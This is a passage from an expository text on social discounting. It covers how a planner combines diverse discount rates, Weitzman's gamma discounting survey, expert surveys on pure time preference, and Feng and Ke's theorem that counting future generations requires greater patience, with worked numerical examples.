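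The difference can reverse a decision. Suppose a project takes one unit from each resident in year 100 and brings two units in year 150. Under today's plan, a unit in year 150 counts for about 60% of a unit in year 100, so the benefit is worth 1.19 units and the project should go ahead. If the residents of year 100 start afresh with equal weights, a unit in year 150 counts for only 34%, so they value the benefit at 0.68 units and cancel the project.

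Letting the residents of year 100 decide respects the people who will bear the burden. But many of the people who would benefit in year 150 won't have been born when the decision is made, so they have no say either, and today's weights happen to protect them. This is a reason to give the residents of year 150 weight of their own, but not a reason to give Ann's and Ben's views about them authority over people in year 100.

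The starting date is also much more arbitrary for a town than for an inheritance. If the town had set equal weights 50 years ago, its impatient half would have only 11% of the weight today, and welfare a century from now would count for 32.5% instead of 18.6%. If the starting date were far enough in the past, the figure would be almost 36.6%, the same as Ann's. A time-consistent planner can thus avoid the conclusion of Theorem 2 in any given year, but its decisions move closer to those of the most patient person over time.

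### Three ways to act when the weights stay the same

A time-invariant planner knows, or should know, that later planners will want to change the plan. Suppose Constantine and Patience share a barrel of wine that they can open only once. It will give each of them 10 units of welfare if they open it now, 15 in period 1 or 23 in period 2. They use equal weights whenever they decide. Discounted to today, the options are worth an average of 10, 9.75 and 10.24 units per person, so they prefer to open it in period 2.

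A naive planner decides to wait for period 2 and assumes that the plan will hold. In period 1, the choice is between 15 units immediately and 23 units a period later, which are then worth 23 × 0.65 = 14.95, so the planner opens the barrel. A committed planner prevents this by locking the barrel until period 2. An anticipating planner has no lock but foresees that waiting would yield only the 15 units in period 1, worth 9.75 today, and so opens the barrel today.

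| Planner | Opens the barrel in | Average value from today's standpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Period 1 | 9.75 |
| Committed | Period 2 | 10.24 |
| Anticipating | Period 0 | 10 |

The naive planner gets the worst of the three results. A planner who followed the weight rule would do as well as the committed one without a lock, because by period 1 Patience would have 61.5% of the weight and waiting would be worth about 15.7 units. The committed planner's successor still wants to open the barrel, but the lock prevents it. Constantine and Patience restrain only themselves when they lock their own barrel, but a town that ties up a fund for a century restrains other people.

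A planner who anticipates later people's choices respects their power to decide, but can leave the generations after them with less. In the oil case, a generation might want to leave oil for its great-grandchildren but expect its grandchildren to use it up. It then has a reason to extract the oil itself, just as the anticipating planner opens the barrel today.

The economist Robert Strotz proposed this approach in 1956 and called it consistent planning. The planner chooses the best action now, given what later planners will actually do. A policy is an equilibrium if no later planner has a reason to depart from it as long as the others follow it. In the barrel example, the planner can find the equilibrium by working backwards from the last period. In *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates*, Deng, Yu and Zhang (2023) study a harder case, in which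 the reward's value changes randomly and there is no final date.

One procedure for finding an equilibrium starts with a list of values at which later planners will stop and take the reward. At every other value, the current planner compares stopping now with waiting until the reward reaches a value on the list. If stopping is better, that value is added to the list. Repeating this until no more values are added produces an equilibrium. There may be several equilibria, and stopping at every value is always one of them, because a planner who expects a successor to stop an instant later gains nothing by waiting.

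Deng and colleagues give conditions under which one equilibrium, the one that stops at the fewest values of the reward, is best whatever the reward's current value. This can fail when the planner doesn't simply add people's valuations. For example, the planner might cap how much any one person's valuation can count, which limits the influence of patient people. With some caps and mixtures of discount rates, the best equilibrium stops at more values than necessary. With others, no equilibrium is best at every value, so the planner's preferred policy depends on the reward's current value.

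## Tastes, ethical judgements and forecasts as sources of disagreement

Ann's discount rate of 1% a year and Ben's of 5% could express three different things.

- Tastes: Ben is less patient than Ann about events in his own life.
- Ethical views: Ben thinks the town ought to give welfare 5% less weight for each year of delay, however he manages his own savings.
- Forecasts: Ben expects safe investments to earn 5% a year over the coming century, so he wants public projects to earn at least as much.

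One person's tastes, ethical judgements and forecasts can each imply a different discount rate. A man who never saves may still believe that the town should treat all generations equally, and expect interest rates of 3%. Neither Ann nor Ben is mistaken if their tastes differ, but at least one is mistaken if their forecasts differ, even though they may agree on ethics. Forecasts of interest rates concern money, whereas tastes and ethical views about time can apply directly to welfare.

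### Impatience about one's own life

A planner who adds up discounted utilities treats Ben's impatience as part of what is good for Ben. That makes sense for benefits Ben would have to wait for, but his impatience is no reason to give a flood less weight because its victims will be born later.

Stern and Nordhaus disagreed partly about whether tastes are the right evidence for climate policy. As Pakhnin explains, Nordhaus started from a market interest rate of 5.5%, which reflects how people save and borrow, and inferred a discount rate for welfare of 1.5%. Stern argued from fairness between generations and discounted welfare at 0.1%, to allow for the chance that later generations won't exist. Welfare a century from now gets 23% of the weight of welfare today at Nordhaus's rate and 90% at Stern's. The estimated damage from one more ton of emissions in 2020 is about $35 with Nordhaus's discounting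 and $300 with Stern's. An average of the two rates would neither describe how people behave nor follow from a moral principle.

Like the group experiments described earlier, a study by Shapiro with 176 subjects found groups more patient than individuals. Pakhnin reports that weekly discount factors were 2% higher for pairs than for individuals, and 4% higher for groups of four. Pakhnin suggests that people become more patient when they think about public goods. Some economists therefore give the planner two discount rates, a high one for private consumption and a low one for public goods such as environmental quality. But with rates of 5% and 1%, a unit of welfare from private consumption in 200 years counts about 1/3,800 as much as a unit from the environment, so the environment alone soon determines long-term policy.

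### Weitzman's survey of economists

Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, combined the opinions of 2,160 economists. He emailed economists with doctorates to ask what real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate they would use to discount the expected costs and benefits of projects to counter climate change. The replies came from 48 countries, according to the textbook chapter *The Rate of Discount for Public Investments*, and many respondents were reluctant to name a single rate. Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, note that the survey invited a "gut feeling" or a guess off the top of the head.

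The answers ran from −3% to 27%. Their mean was 3.96%, their standard deviation was 2.94 percentage points, and the most common answer was 2%. Weitzman calculated the present value of a payment in t years at each economist's rate and then averaged those values, just as the town discounts Ann's and Ben's utilities before adding them.

The answers closely followed a gamma distribution, a curve that rises to a single peak and has a long tail of high values. Averaging over this curve produces a short formula. If μ is the mean rate and σ the standard deviation, one pound in t years is worth

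A(t) = (1 + tσ²/μ)^(−μ²/σ²)

and the discount rate that applies to year t alone is

R(t) = μ/(1 + tσ²/μ)

With Weitzman's figures, σ²/μ is 0.0218 and μ²/σ² is 1.81. For t = 100, the formula gives 3.18^(−1.81), or 0.122, so £1,000 in a century is worth £122 today. At a constant 3.96% it would be worth £19. The rate for the hundredth year is 3.96%/3.18, or about 1.2%. If all the economists had given the same answer, σ would be zero and the rate would never fall. (If σ equals μ, the gamma distribution is the exponential distribution that made a society of exponential discounters hyperbolic.)

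Weitzman rounded these results into a schedule: 4% for the first five years, 3% for years 6 to 25, 2% for years 26 to 75, 1% for years 76 to 300 and zero after that. Freeman and Groom instead calculate the average annual rate over the whole period, which falls more slowly. They also use pairs of answers with the same mean to show how the decline depends on the spread of opinion.

| Wait | Answers of 3% and 5% | Answers of 1% and 7% | Weitzman's survey |
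|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.00% |
| 30 years | 3.9% | 2.8% | 3.29% |
| 100 years | 3.6% | 1.7% | 2.41% |
| 400 years | 3.2% | 1.2% | 1.27% |

Freeman and Groom fitted the gamma curve to the positive answers by a different statistical method and got a narrower spread, which makes £1,000 in a century worth about £90 now instead of £122. A project that returns £10 in a century for every £1 spent now would therefore fail with their curve but pass with the other, although both are based on the same survey.

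*The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) defends the method by arguing that people with high discount rates care little about the distant future, so the decision should reflect the preferences of those who do care. In the very long run, the method leads to what the paper calls a "dictatorship of the patient". The defense works only if the answers express tastes or ethical views, because an economist who forecasts low interest rates has no greater stake in the future than one who forecasts high rates.

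### When the answers are forecasts

Weitzman's question could be read as asking for either a forecast or an ethical judgement. Freeman and Groom point out that "interest rate" suggests a forecast, while the mention of climate change may have led people to think about ethics. The two readings require different calculations.

If the answers are ethical views, asking more economists gives a better picture of the disagreement but doesn't reduce it. Freeman and Groom think Weitzman's average is then defensible, though still contentious. One possible justification is to imagine the experts trading with each other in a market, each with logarithmic utility. Each expert's influence on the market discount rate is then proportional to their wealth multiplied by their rate of pure time preference. Weitzman's equal weights require this product to be the same for everyone, so an expert with a 1% rate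 would need five times the wealth of one with a 5% rate. With equal wealth, the impatient expert would have five times the influence, just as Ben does in the scaled sum. Majority voting would instead favor the median answer, which was 3% in Weitzman's survey. At that rate, £1,000 in a century is worth about £50 today.

If the answers are forecasts of the same future interest rate, a planner should first pool them into one better forecast. Suppose n experts make independent errors with standard deviation σ and no shared bias. The uncertainty about their mean forecast shrinks as n grows, and Freeman and Groom show that the average discount rate over H years is

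R(H) = mean forecast − σ²H/(2n)

With 2,160 independent experts, the rate over a century is 0.002 percentage points below the mean forecast, so the schedule is almost flat. But experts read the same research and share many errors. If their answers contain only as much information as 12 independent forecasts, the rate falls by 0.36 points over a century. Weitzman didn't ask how people had reached their answers, so nobody can tell from the survey how many independent forecasts they are equivalent to.

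Freeman and Groom calculated the present value of several long-term costs and benefits under each reading. The forecast column in the table assumes the equivalent of 12 independent experts. The Green Book is the UK Treasury's manual for appraising public projects.

| Cost or benefit | Ethical views | Green Book rates | Forecasts | Constant 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from one ton of carbon | $15.93 | $10.15 | $5.35 | $5.71 |
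| Decommissioning old UK nuclear plants | £45.0bn | £43.8bn | £37.6bn | £39.1bn |
| The same decommissioning, 50 years later | £13.4bn | £9.6bn | £4.9bn | £5.3bn |
| Benefits of the first phase of the HS2 railway | £21.0bn | £18.7bn | £12.9bn | £14.0bn |

The estimated damage from carbon is about three times as high if the surveyed economists were expressing ethical views as it is if they were making forecasts. But treating their answers as forecasts may make the future look too predictable, because nobody knows what interest rates will be in a hundred years, and errors from this shared ignorance don't cancel out, however many people a survey includes.

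Even a planner who faces real uncertainty about interest rates may not be justified in averaging discount factors. Gollier (2016), in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, shows that a planner who maximizes expected discounted utility would not, in general, follow Weitzman's rule.

### What the experts disagree about

A better survey would ask about ethics and forecasts separately. In 2014, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, contacted 627 economists who had published on discounting in leading journals, and 185 of them answered the numerical questions. Several questions concerned the parts of the Ramsey formula, which gives the discount rate for money as

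r = δ + ηg

Here δ is the rate of pure time preference and g is the expected growth of consumption per person. Like γ in the trading example, η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Choosing δ and η is largely an ethical judgement, while g is a forecast.

The economists recommended discount rates from 0 to 10%, with a mean of 2.27% and a median of 2%. They agreed more about which rates they could accept. More than three-quarters found 2% acceptable, and 92% of them would be comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%. They disagreed more about pure time preference, where the most common answer was zero, the median 0.5%, the mean 1.1% and the highest 8%.

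Drupp and colleagues also asked how much weight governments should give to justice between generations and how much to forecasts of financial returns. On average, respondents gave justice 62% of the weight, and 80% gave some weight to both. Those who gave all the weight to justice recommended discount rates about two percentage points lower than those who gave it none. If the economists in Weitzman's survey thought the same way, neither of Freeman and Groom's readings fits most of them. Freeman and Groom recommend a mixed approach when ethical answers contain forecasts of growth, which later events can confirm or refute. A planner would pool the growth forecasts first and treat only the rest as lasting disagreement.

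The planner would still have to decide what to average. The mean rate of pure time preference, 1.1%, gives welfare 500 years ahead a weight of about 0.4%, and the median rate gives it 8%. Averaging the discount factors instead gives it at least 23%, because the 38% of economists who chose a rate of 0.1% or less contribute that much on their own.

Applying the Ramsey formula to the economists' own answers gives an average rate of 3.48%, more than a percentage point above the rate they recommended. Their comments suggest that this is partly because many wanted a lower rate, either because growth is uncertain or because environmental goods will become scarcer and more valuable relative to other goods.

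Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, asked philosophers the same questions. They found only 46 with relevant publications, of whom 29 replied and 15 gave numbers. Some questions received as few as 10 answers.

| Median answer | Economists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended discount rate for money | 2.0% | 2.4% |
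| Pure time preference, δ | 0.5% | 0.075% |
| Loss of value as people get richer, η | 1 | 1.25 |
| Weight on justice between generations | 70% | 80% |

The mean recommended rate was 2.27% among both philosophers and economists. Nesje and colleagues also entered each group's median δ and η into a model of the climate and the economy. With either group's values, the best policy limited warming to about 1.4°C by 2100. The estimated damage from a ton of carbon dioxide in 2020 was $219 with the philosophers' values and $227 with the economists'.

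This agreement depends on economic growth. The philosophers' lower δ reduces their discount rate, but their higher η raises it when people expect to become richer. With growth of 1.7% a year, the economists' average forecast, the formula gives 2.2% for both sets of median values. If growth stopped, which is when future people would most need help, the philosophers' rate would be 0.075% and the economists' 0.5%. A payment made in a century would then keep 93% of its value at the philosophers' rate and 61% at the economists'.

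The philosophers' numbers also come from an unusual minority, because many were unwilling to reduce the question to a few parameters. Those who did answer disagreed. One thought time had no moral significance, while another thought we may give more weight to people who are nearer and dearer to us.

### Combining ethical theories

More data will not settle a disagreement like the one between those two philosophers. Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, accept that some normative disagreements are permanent. They propose combining diverse theories of welfare over time instead of taking the discount rate from markets or a single ethical theory. A government has to decide whether to build a flood barrier even if moral philosophers never agree, and adopting one contested theory would ignore the others.

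Adding the theories' valuations of a whole policy preserves any agreement among them, whereas averaging their discount rates might not. But adding valuations brings back the other problems of a weighted sum, including present bias and the choice of a common scale.

The passage of time is harder to handle when the planner is weighing theories rather than people. The weight rule would keep the planner to earlier plans by giving the patient theory more weight each year. Bertha's larger share made sense because Ada had already spent most of hers, but an ethical theory doesn't spend anything or become more credible because ten years have passed.

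### Planners who may change their minds

In *Nondogmatic Social Discounting*, Millner (2020) looks for agreement without combining the theories. Each planner in his model has a personal theory of welfare over time but accepts that it may change. He proves that all such planners agree on the long-run discount rate, however much their current theories differ.

A simple example shows how this works. Let Ann's factor of 0.99 and Ben's of 0.95 now be ethical views, and suppose that every year each planner has a 1 in 40 chance of switching to the other's view. A planner values the future as their later self will value it, whichever view that self holds. If u is this year's welfare and V′ is the value that each view will give to the future next year, then

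V(Ann) = u + 0.99 × [0.975V′(Ann) + 0.025V′(Ben)]

V(Ben) = u + 0.95 × [0.975V′(Ben) + 0.025V′(Ann)]

Ann and Ben each value welfare in year 100 through a chain of 100 such steps, and at each step the planner's later self may hold either view. A planner's present view strongly affects the first steps but has little effect on steps many years later. Ann's weight for year 100 falls from 36.6% to 11.7%, and Ben's rises from 0.6% to 5.5%. After that, both planners discount welfare at about 2.3% per year.

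Ann and Ben agree on the long-run rate, but Ann still gives distant welfare about 2.1 times as much weight as Ben does because the early steps differ. Building the flood barrier requires a weight above 10%, so Ann would still build it and Ben would still refuse. The common rate also depends on how often views change. If each planner tossed a coin every year to decide which view to hold, the long-run factor would be 0.97.

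Policy disagreements can still become much smaller. *Nondogmatic Climate Policy* (2022) applies the theory to the damage from carbon emissions. If planners allow for one change of view every 40 years, the range of their recommended values narrows by a factor of five.

A critic would reject the premise that planners should defer to whatever they may later believe. Suppose Ann thinks all generations count equally, so she uses a discount factor of 1. If she has a 1 in 40 chance each year of adopting Ben's view, he has the same chance of adopting hers, and she defers to her possible later views, the weight she gives to welfare in year 100 falls from 100% to 27%. In the long run she discounts at 1.5% a year, although she believes any discounting of welfare is wrong. She could reply that adopting Ben's view would be a mistake to guard against, and that the chance of it doesn't make later people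 matter less.

Deference is more reasonable if Ann expects only better arguments to change her mind. But if good arguments for discounting may exist, she has a reason to be less confident in her view, and she can allow for that by giving Ben's theory some weight now. If she expects fashion or self-interest to change her mind, she has little reason to defer. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so she can't use Millner's theorem to decide which changes of view deserve respect.

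### Official discount rates

Governments have adopted declining discount rates without settling which kind of disagreement justifies them. The 2003 edition of the UK Green Book set a rate of 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% for years 31 to 75, 2.5% up to year 125, 2% up to year 200, 1.5% up to year 300 and 1% after that. Under this schedule, a benefit of £1,000 in a century is worth about £51 today, compared with £32 at a constant 3.5%. The British government used the schedule to evaluate the HS2 railway. Freeman and Groom report that France, Norway and Denmark also recommended declining rates by 2014.

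The reason the discount rate declines affects what a government should do later. If it applies the same schedule afresh every year, it may cancel projects it approved earlier. Pakhnin cites Newell and Pizer's argument that "time inconsistency" is a misleading name for this when the decline comes from uncertainty, because nobody knows in advance that the plan will change. A government that learns more about interest rates has a good reason to revise its plans. If the decline comes from lasting ethical disagreement, the government may reverse its decision without having learned anything.

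American guidance on discount rates has changed repeatedly. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal cost-benefit analysis, told agencies in the 1990s to use a real rate of 7%, and in 2003 it added a rate of 3%. Nesje and colleagues report that the first Trump administration's estimate of the damage from carbon was one-seventh as large at 7% as at 3%. They also describe an interim Environmental Protection Agency estimate of $190 per ton of carbon dioxide, which uses a discount rate that starts at 2% and declines. The Office adopted a default rate of 2% in November 2023, but an executive order of January 2025 instructed it to return to the 2003 guidance. A benefit of $1,000 in a century is worth about $138 today at a constant 2%, $52 at 3% and $1.15 at 7%.

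## Counting future generations in their own right

So far, the future residents whom the flood barrier will protect have counted only as much as living people care about them. A planner can instead include these residents' own utilities in the sum.

The simplest model has one person in each generation, and each person lives for one period. Person 0 is alive now, and person t will live t periods from now. Everyone gives their own welfare a weight of one and multiplies later people's welfare by d for each period of delay. If uₜ is the welfare of period t, their utilities are

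U₀ = u₀ + du₁ + d²u₂ + …

U₁ = u₁ + du₂ + d²u₃ + …

and so on. The planner wants a weighted sum of these utilities that discounts welfare by a constant factor, b:

u₀ + bu₁ + b²u₂ + …

We can find the weights one period at a time.

- Period 0: only person 0 cares about this period, so person 0 has a weight of 1.
- Period 1: person 0's concern contributes d and the planner needs b, so person 1 has a weight of b − d.
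- Period 2: person 0 contributes d² and person 1 contributes d(b − d), which add up to bd. The planner needs b², so person 2 has a weight of b(b − d).

Continuing in this way gives each later person t a weight of bᵗ⁻¹(b − d), which is positive only if b is greater than d. If d is 0.95, for example, b must be greater than 0.95.

| Planner's factor, b | Person 0 | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
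| 0.99 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.0396 | 0.0392 |
| 0.90 | 1 | −0.05 | −0.045 | −0.0405 |

A planner with a discount factor of 0.90 can reject a change that benefits some generations and harms none. Suppose a project reduces welfare by 0.92 units now and raises it by one unit next period. Person 0, whose discount factor is 0.95, gains 0.03 on balance, person 1 gains a full unit and nobody else is affected, but the planner counts a net loss of 0.02. A planner who uses exactly 0.95 gives every later person a weight of zero. A planner with a constant factor who gives later people positive weight must therefore be more patient than the people in the model.

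When period 1 arrives, the planner drops person 0 from the sum and gives person 1 a weight of 1. This doesn't change the ranking of later policies, because the planner still discounts by 0.99. The length of a period doesn't affect the condition, because if b is greater than d over one year, it is also greater over 25 years.

### Earlier versions of the argument

Caplin and Leahy argue that policymakers should be more patient than private citizens, because people may come to regret their past spending. Someone who spends heavily at 30 may wish at 60 that they had saved more, because the pleasures they enjoyed at 30 now matter less to them. A planner who gives any weight to the 60-year-old's view will favor more saving than the 30-year-old does. They conclude that private choices define only "the most short-sighted Pareto optimum", the efficient outcome in which the earliest view gets all the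 weight.

Farhi and Werning (2007), in *Inequality and Social Discounting*, study families whose members care about their descendants. People's needs vary unpredictably, and a planner can't observe them. To discourage false claims of need, the planner can let people consume more now only if their descendants get less. If only the first generation's welfare counts, efficiency requires inequality to grow without limit while everyone's consumption falls towards zero. If the planner also values later generations directly, the social discount factor is higher than the private one. However small that difference is, consumption then tends to return towards the average, and no family stays in misery forever.

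An earlier version, *Inequality, Social Discounting and Estate Taxation* (Farhi and Werning, 2005), shows that the planner in the same model can achieve the best outcome with an income tax and a progressive estate tax. Under the estate tax, more fortunate parents face higher marginal rates on what they leave to their children. The question was not new, since Farhi and Werning cite a 1989 article by Douglas Bernheim on altruism between generations and social welfare.

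### Feng and Ke's theorem

Both pairs of economists reached their conclusions about patience without letting people differ in their discount factors. Feng and Ke ask whom the planner has to be more patient than when people do differ. In their model, each generation has the same number of people, everyone lives for one period, and each person has one child, who inherits their discount function and tastes. Everyone cares about present and later consumption but not about the past. The planner must meet three conditions:

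- The planner maximizes expected discounted utility, with one constant discount factor and one momentary utility function that never changes.
- If every person of every present and future generation prefers one policy to another, the planner does too. Feng and Ke call this intergenerational Pareto.
- Nobody is ignored, so a gain in any person's utility, with everyone else's unchanged, makes the outcome better.

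Harsanyi's theorem implies that the planner's objective must be a weighted sum of the utilities of everyone alive now or later, and the third condition makes all the weights positive. Feng and Ke find that the lowest discount factor the planner can use depends on people's long-run discount factors, which are the factors they apply between successive periods in the distant future. An exponential discounter applies the same factor between all successive periods, so that is also their long-run factor. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter with weights of 1, 0.76 and 0.722 on the first three periods has a long-run factor of 0.722/0.76, or 0.95.

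| People's momentary utilities | Time horizon | The planner's factor must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Finite | The least patient person's long-run factor |
| Linearly independent | Finite | The most patient person's long-run factor |
| Either | Infinite | The most patient person's long-run factor |

Linear independence means nobody's momentary utility is a weighted combination of other people's. Feng and Ke point out that this is the normal case when there are enough different goods, and that identical tastes are a rare exception. The finite cut-offs are exact if everyone discounts exponentially. If people have present bias, any discount factor above the cut-off still works, and any discount factor below it fails once the horizon is long enough.

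When people discount hyperbolically, their long-run discount factor is 1, so any constant positive discount rate eventually gives future welfare less weight than the present generation alone does. Suppose everyone gives welfare t periods ahead a weight of 1/(1 + 0.05t) and the planner uses a discount factor of 0.99. In period 270, the planner's weight is 6.6%, but the present generation's concern alone contributes 6.9%. Later generations can only add to that, so no set of positive weights on the generations gives the planner's figure.

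### Why different tastes raise the cut-off

If Ann and Ben have identical tastes, the planner can use a discount factor of 0.97 over a finite horizon only by giving Ann's family very little weight, because Ann's own discounting would otherwise make the sum too patient. For a horizon of 100 periods, Ann's share of the present generation's weight must be below 13%, since she discounts the last period to 0.366 and 13% of that already equals the planner's 0.048. For 1,000 periods, her share must be below two billionths. Ann still formally counts, but a weight this small gives her almost no protection. If the horizon is infinite, no positive share is small enough, and the cut-off for the planner's discount factor rises to Ann's 0.99.

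Now suppose that Ann and her descendants care only about the town's parks, and Ben and his descendants care only about its roads. The planner gives the two goods equal weight. A project would reduce the welfare from parks by 0.98 units now and increase it by one unit next period. The project is worth +0.01 to Ann and +1 to her child. Adding a tiny improvement to next period's roads would win the support of Ben's family, who are otherwise indifferent. But a planner with a discount factor of 0.97 would still calculate a small net loss and block the project.

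If Ben had shared Ann's tastes, he would have valued this project at −0.03, and his impatience about parks would have prevented unanimity. When his tastes differ, he does not object, so the planner must be at least as patient about parks as Ann is.

The same conflict appears in the weights. Ann has half of the present weight, so she contributes 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 to the weight on next period's parks. A planner with a discount factor of 0.97 gives those parks a weight of only 0.5 × 0.97 = 0.485, so Ann's child would need a weight of −0.01 to make up the difference. Ben's child can't offset the excess, because that child cares only about roads. If the planner's factor is 0.995, both children's weights are positive, at 0.0025 for Ann's child and 0.0225 for Ben's.

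If several people share each set of tastes, the planner's discount factor must exceed the highest factor among the least patient members of each group. Suppose two park lovers have factors of 0.99 and 0.96, and two road lovers have factors of 0.97 and 0.95. The least patient members have factors of 0.96 and 0.95, so the cut-off is 0.96. The planner's choice between parks and roads doesn't affect the cut-off, provided that both count.

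The cut-off jumps as soon as tastes differ even slightly. This makes the result less practical than it looks, because the planner may be blocking only projects that bring everyone a tiny gain. A planner who tolerates very small violations of unanimity could use a lower factor when tastes are nearly the same.

### Why the dictatorship result no longer applies

Jackson and Yariv's theorem requires unanimity only among people who are all present at the start, and adding more such people to a weighted sum doesn't remove its present bias. Later generations give full weight to their own period and none to anything before it, so Feng and Ke describe them as "infinitely patient" between the preceding period and their own. Each new generation therefore adds weight to later periods, and the planner can choose how much weight each one adds so that the discount factor is constant.

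For example, suppose Ann and Ben have equal weights and the planner uses a discount factor of 0.995. Together they give next period's welfare a weight of 0.97, so the next generation must contribute the remaining 0.025. For the period after, the planner needs a weight of 0.990. Ann and Ben contribute 0.941, their children 0.024 and their grandchildren the remaining 0.025. Everyone has a positive weight, and the planner doesn't have to adopt any one person's discount factor.

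The planner can also reject some projects that all living people want. Ann and Ben both supported the earlier project that gave one unit now, took ten in year 50 and returned 22 in year 100. By year 50, people who discount like Ben will value the rest of the project at −8.3 units, so they would object. Because not every generation supports the project, the planner can refuse it without violating intergenerational Pareto.

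The escape depends on later people caring less about the past than earlier people did. If every generation valued past welfare on the first generation's terms, then at d = 0.95 last period's welfare would count 1/0.95 times as much as this period's. All generations would rank policies identically, and adding later ones would change nothing. Feng and Ke (2018), in *Supplement to “Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto”*, consider a more plausible case in which people discount the past and the future by the same factor. They prove that if this factor is 0.95, a planner in the first period can use any factor between 0.95 and 1/0.95 (about 1.05).

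### A lower limit on patience

The theorem sets a minimum discount factor, and the planner can choose any higher one. If Ann and Ben have different tastes, the planner's factor must be above 0.99, so welfare in year 100 must count for more than 36.6%, and the town should build the flood barrier. When only Ann and Ben counted, 36.6% was the most an additive objective could give year 100 without overruling them both. If their tastes are identical and the horizon is finite, the weight on year 100 only has to exceed Ben's 0.6%, which doesn't settle whether to build the barrier.

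Feng and Ke think their result can justify a rate of pure time preference close to zero, like the Stern review's. Whether the result requires such a rate depends on how patient the most patient person in the population is. If one resident with a discount factor of 0.999 and distinct tastes joins Ann and Ben, the weight at year 100 must be above 90.5%. One person can raise the minimum for everybody, just as one very impatient person can sharply lower a geometric mean.

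For a finite horizon, the planner can even use a factor above 1 and give later welfare more weight than present welfare. With d at 0.95 and b at 1.01, the first three people have weights of 1, 0.06 and 0.0606. These are all positive, so an argument against favoring later people in this way needs another basis, such as a principle of equal treatment.

### Whether the altruism should count

Person 100's welfare counts in that person's own utility and in the utility of everyone who lives earlier. With d at 0.95 and b at 0.99, welfare in period 100 has a total weight of 0.366. Of this, 0.015 comes from the weight on person 100's own utility and 0.006 from person 0's concern. The other 0.345, or about 94%, comes from the concern of the 99 people in between.

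Double counting can make an apparently impartial rule favor later generations. If a planner gives every generation's utility the same weight, the weight on welfare is 1 in period 0, 1.95 in period 1 and 2.85 in period 2, and it approaches 20 in later periods. Later people's welfare counts for more only because more people have lived before them and cared about them.

Excluding altruism from the sum, as some economists want to do, would avoid this, but it would also remove the lower limit on patience. If people care only about their own period, d is zero, and the planner's discount factor only has to be above zero. A planner with a factor of 0.5 would then violate no unanimous preference, because each later person would still have a positive weight. The theorem requires patience only because present people care about later ones and the planner respects that concern.

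If Ann is happier because she expects later residents to be safe, the barrier benefits both her and them, and a sum of welfare should include both benefits. But if she only judges that the town ought to protect them, her discount factor is an opinion about how much they should count. Adding that opinion to a sum that already includes their welfare counts the same reason for protecting them twice.

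Feng and Ke also apply their result to one person at different ages, treating the person's future selves as the later generations. Economists often judge the welfare of a quasi-hyperbolic discounter by the long-run discount factor alone, because they see the extra impatience about the present as a source of inconsistency. If that factor is 0.95, using any constant factor of 0.95 or more respects every preference that all the person's selves share, but using a lower one does not if the person's life is long enough.

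### Whether children inherit their parents' preferences

The planner can't ask unborn people how they will discount, so the model has them discount as their parents do. In the supplement, Feng and Ke let discount functions change between generations while each family's tastes stay the same. If tastes are linearly independent, the planner's discount factor must exceed the long-run factor of the most patient person in any generation. A planner who expects patience to increase over the next two centuries would have to use the higher factor now.

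Changes in taste cause a more basic problem, which doesn't depend on discounting. Suppose each generation has one person, and the first cares only about parks and the second only about roads. The planner's momentary utility in the first period must depend only on parks, because nobody else cares about that period. In the second period, roads must count too, so the planner can't use the same momentary utility in both periods.

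Feng and Ke solve this by letting tastes depend on the date. Ann then values the roads of year 100 the way her descendants will. This altruism is demanding because people often want later generations to enjoy what they enjoy themselves. The planner must also predict those later tastes.

### How often every generation agrees

Few real policies have the support of every person who will ever live. The flood barrier doesn't, because Ben opposes it, so intergenerational Pareto alone doesn't settle whether the town should build. It does so only when combined with the requirement that the planner use one constant factor for all decisions. The planner must choose a factor that never contradicts a unanimous preference, and then apply the same factor to disputed cases.

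The theorem therefore depends largely on requiring the planner's discount factor to be constant. When Feng and Ke drop that requirement for an infinite horizon, the planner's long-run factor must still be at least as high as the most patient person's. But the equal-weight sum of Ann's and Ben's utilities already meets that condition without counting later generations, because its effective factor approaches 0.99. So without a constant factor, the bound no longer shows that counting later generations makes the planner more patient.

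Unanimity would apply more often if fewer people had to agree. Feng and Ke consider a planner who follows the shared preferences of a selected group from each generation. If each generation's group includes every type of taste in the population, the planner can use any discount factor above that of the most patient person selected. But the planner can then ignore everyone outside the group, and somebody must decide whom to select. Feng and Ke also mention acting whenever a certain fraction of people agree, but point out that this rule might not produce a weighted sum.

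### Whether only living people have authority

Eckstein and Marglin would reject the theorem's starting point, because they hold that a government answers to the present public. Feng and Ke list Joe Bain on the same side, and list Amartya Sen, Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow among the economists who favor counting future generations. Feng and Ke give the example of a generation that unanimously wants to damage the environment to consume more. A planner must allow this if bound by the unanimous wishes of the living, but can refuse if later generations also count.

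Marglin's objection concerns who may decide, but the theorem only ranks policies. It doesn't give anyone the power to impose that ranking on voters. A planner with such power might also misjudge what future people want, and those people couldn't correct the mistake.

### When generations live at the same time

People in Feng and Ke's model never live alongside their parents or children. Real generations overlap, so a planner deciding how much to favor later generations must also decide how to weigh the living old against the living young. Eden (2023), in *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate*, shows that these are the same decision if the planner respects people's own choices about when to consume.

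Take someone who is old now and someone who is young now and will be old next period, and suppose that everyone consumes the same amount. The argument has three steps:

- The planner considers one extra unit of consumption for today's old person as good as M extra units for today's young person.
- The young person would accept MR extra units in old age in place of M units now.
- The planner therefore considers one unit for today's old person as good as MR units for next period's old person.

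If r is the social discount rate for consumption, then 1 + r = MR. A planner who treats the old and the young equally sets M = 1, and one who ignores people's dates of birth sets r = 0. A planner can do both only if R = 1, which means people need no compensation for waiting until old age. Most people do want some compensation, so the planner must either give up one kind of equality or override people's preferences about their own lives.

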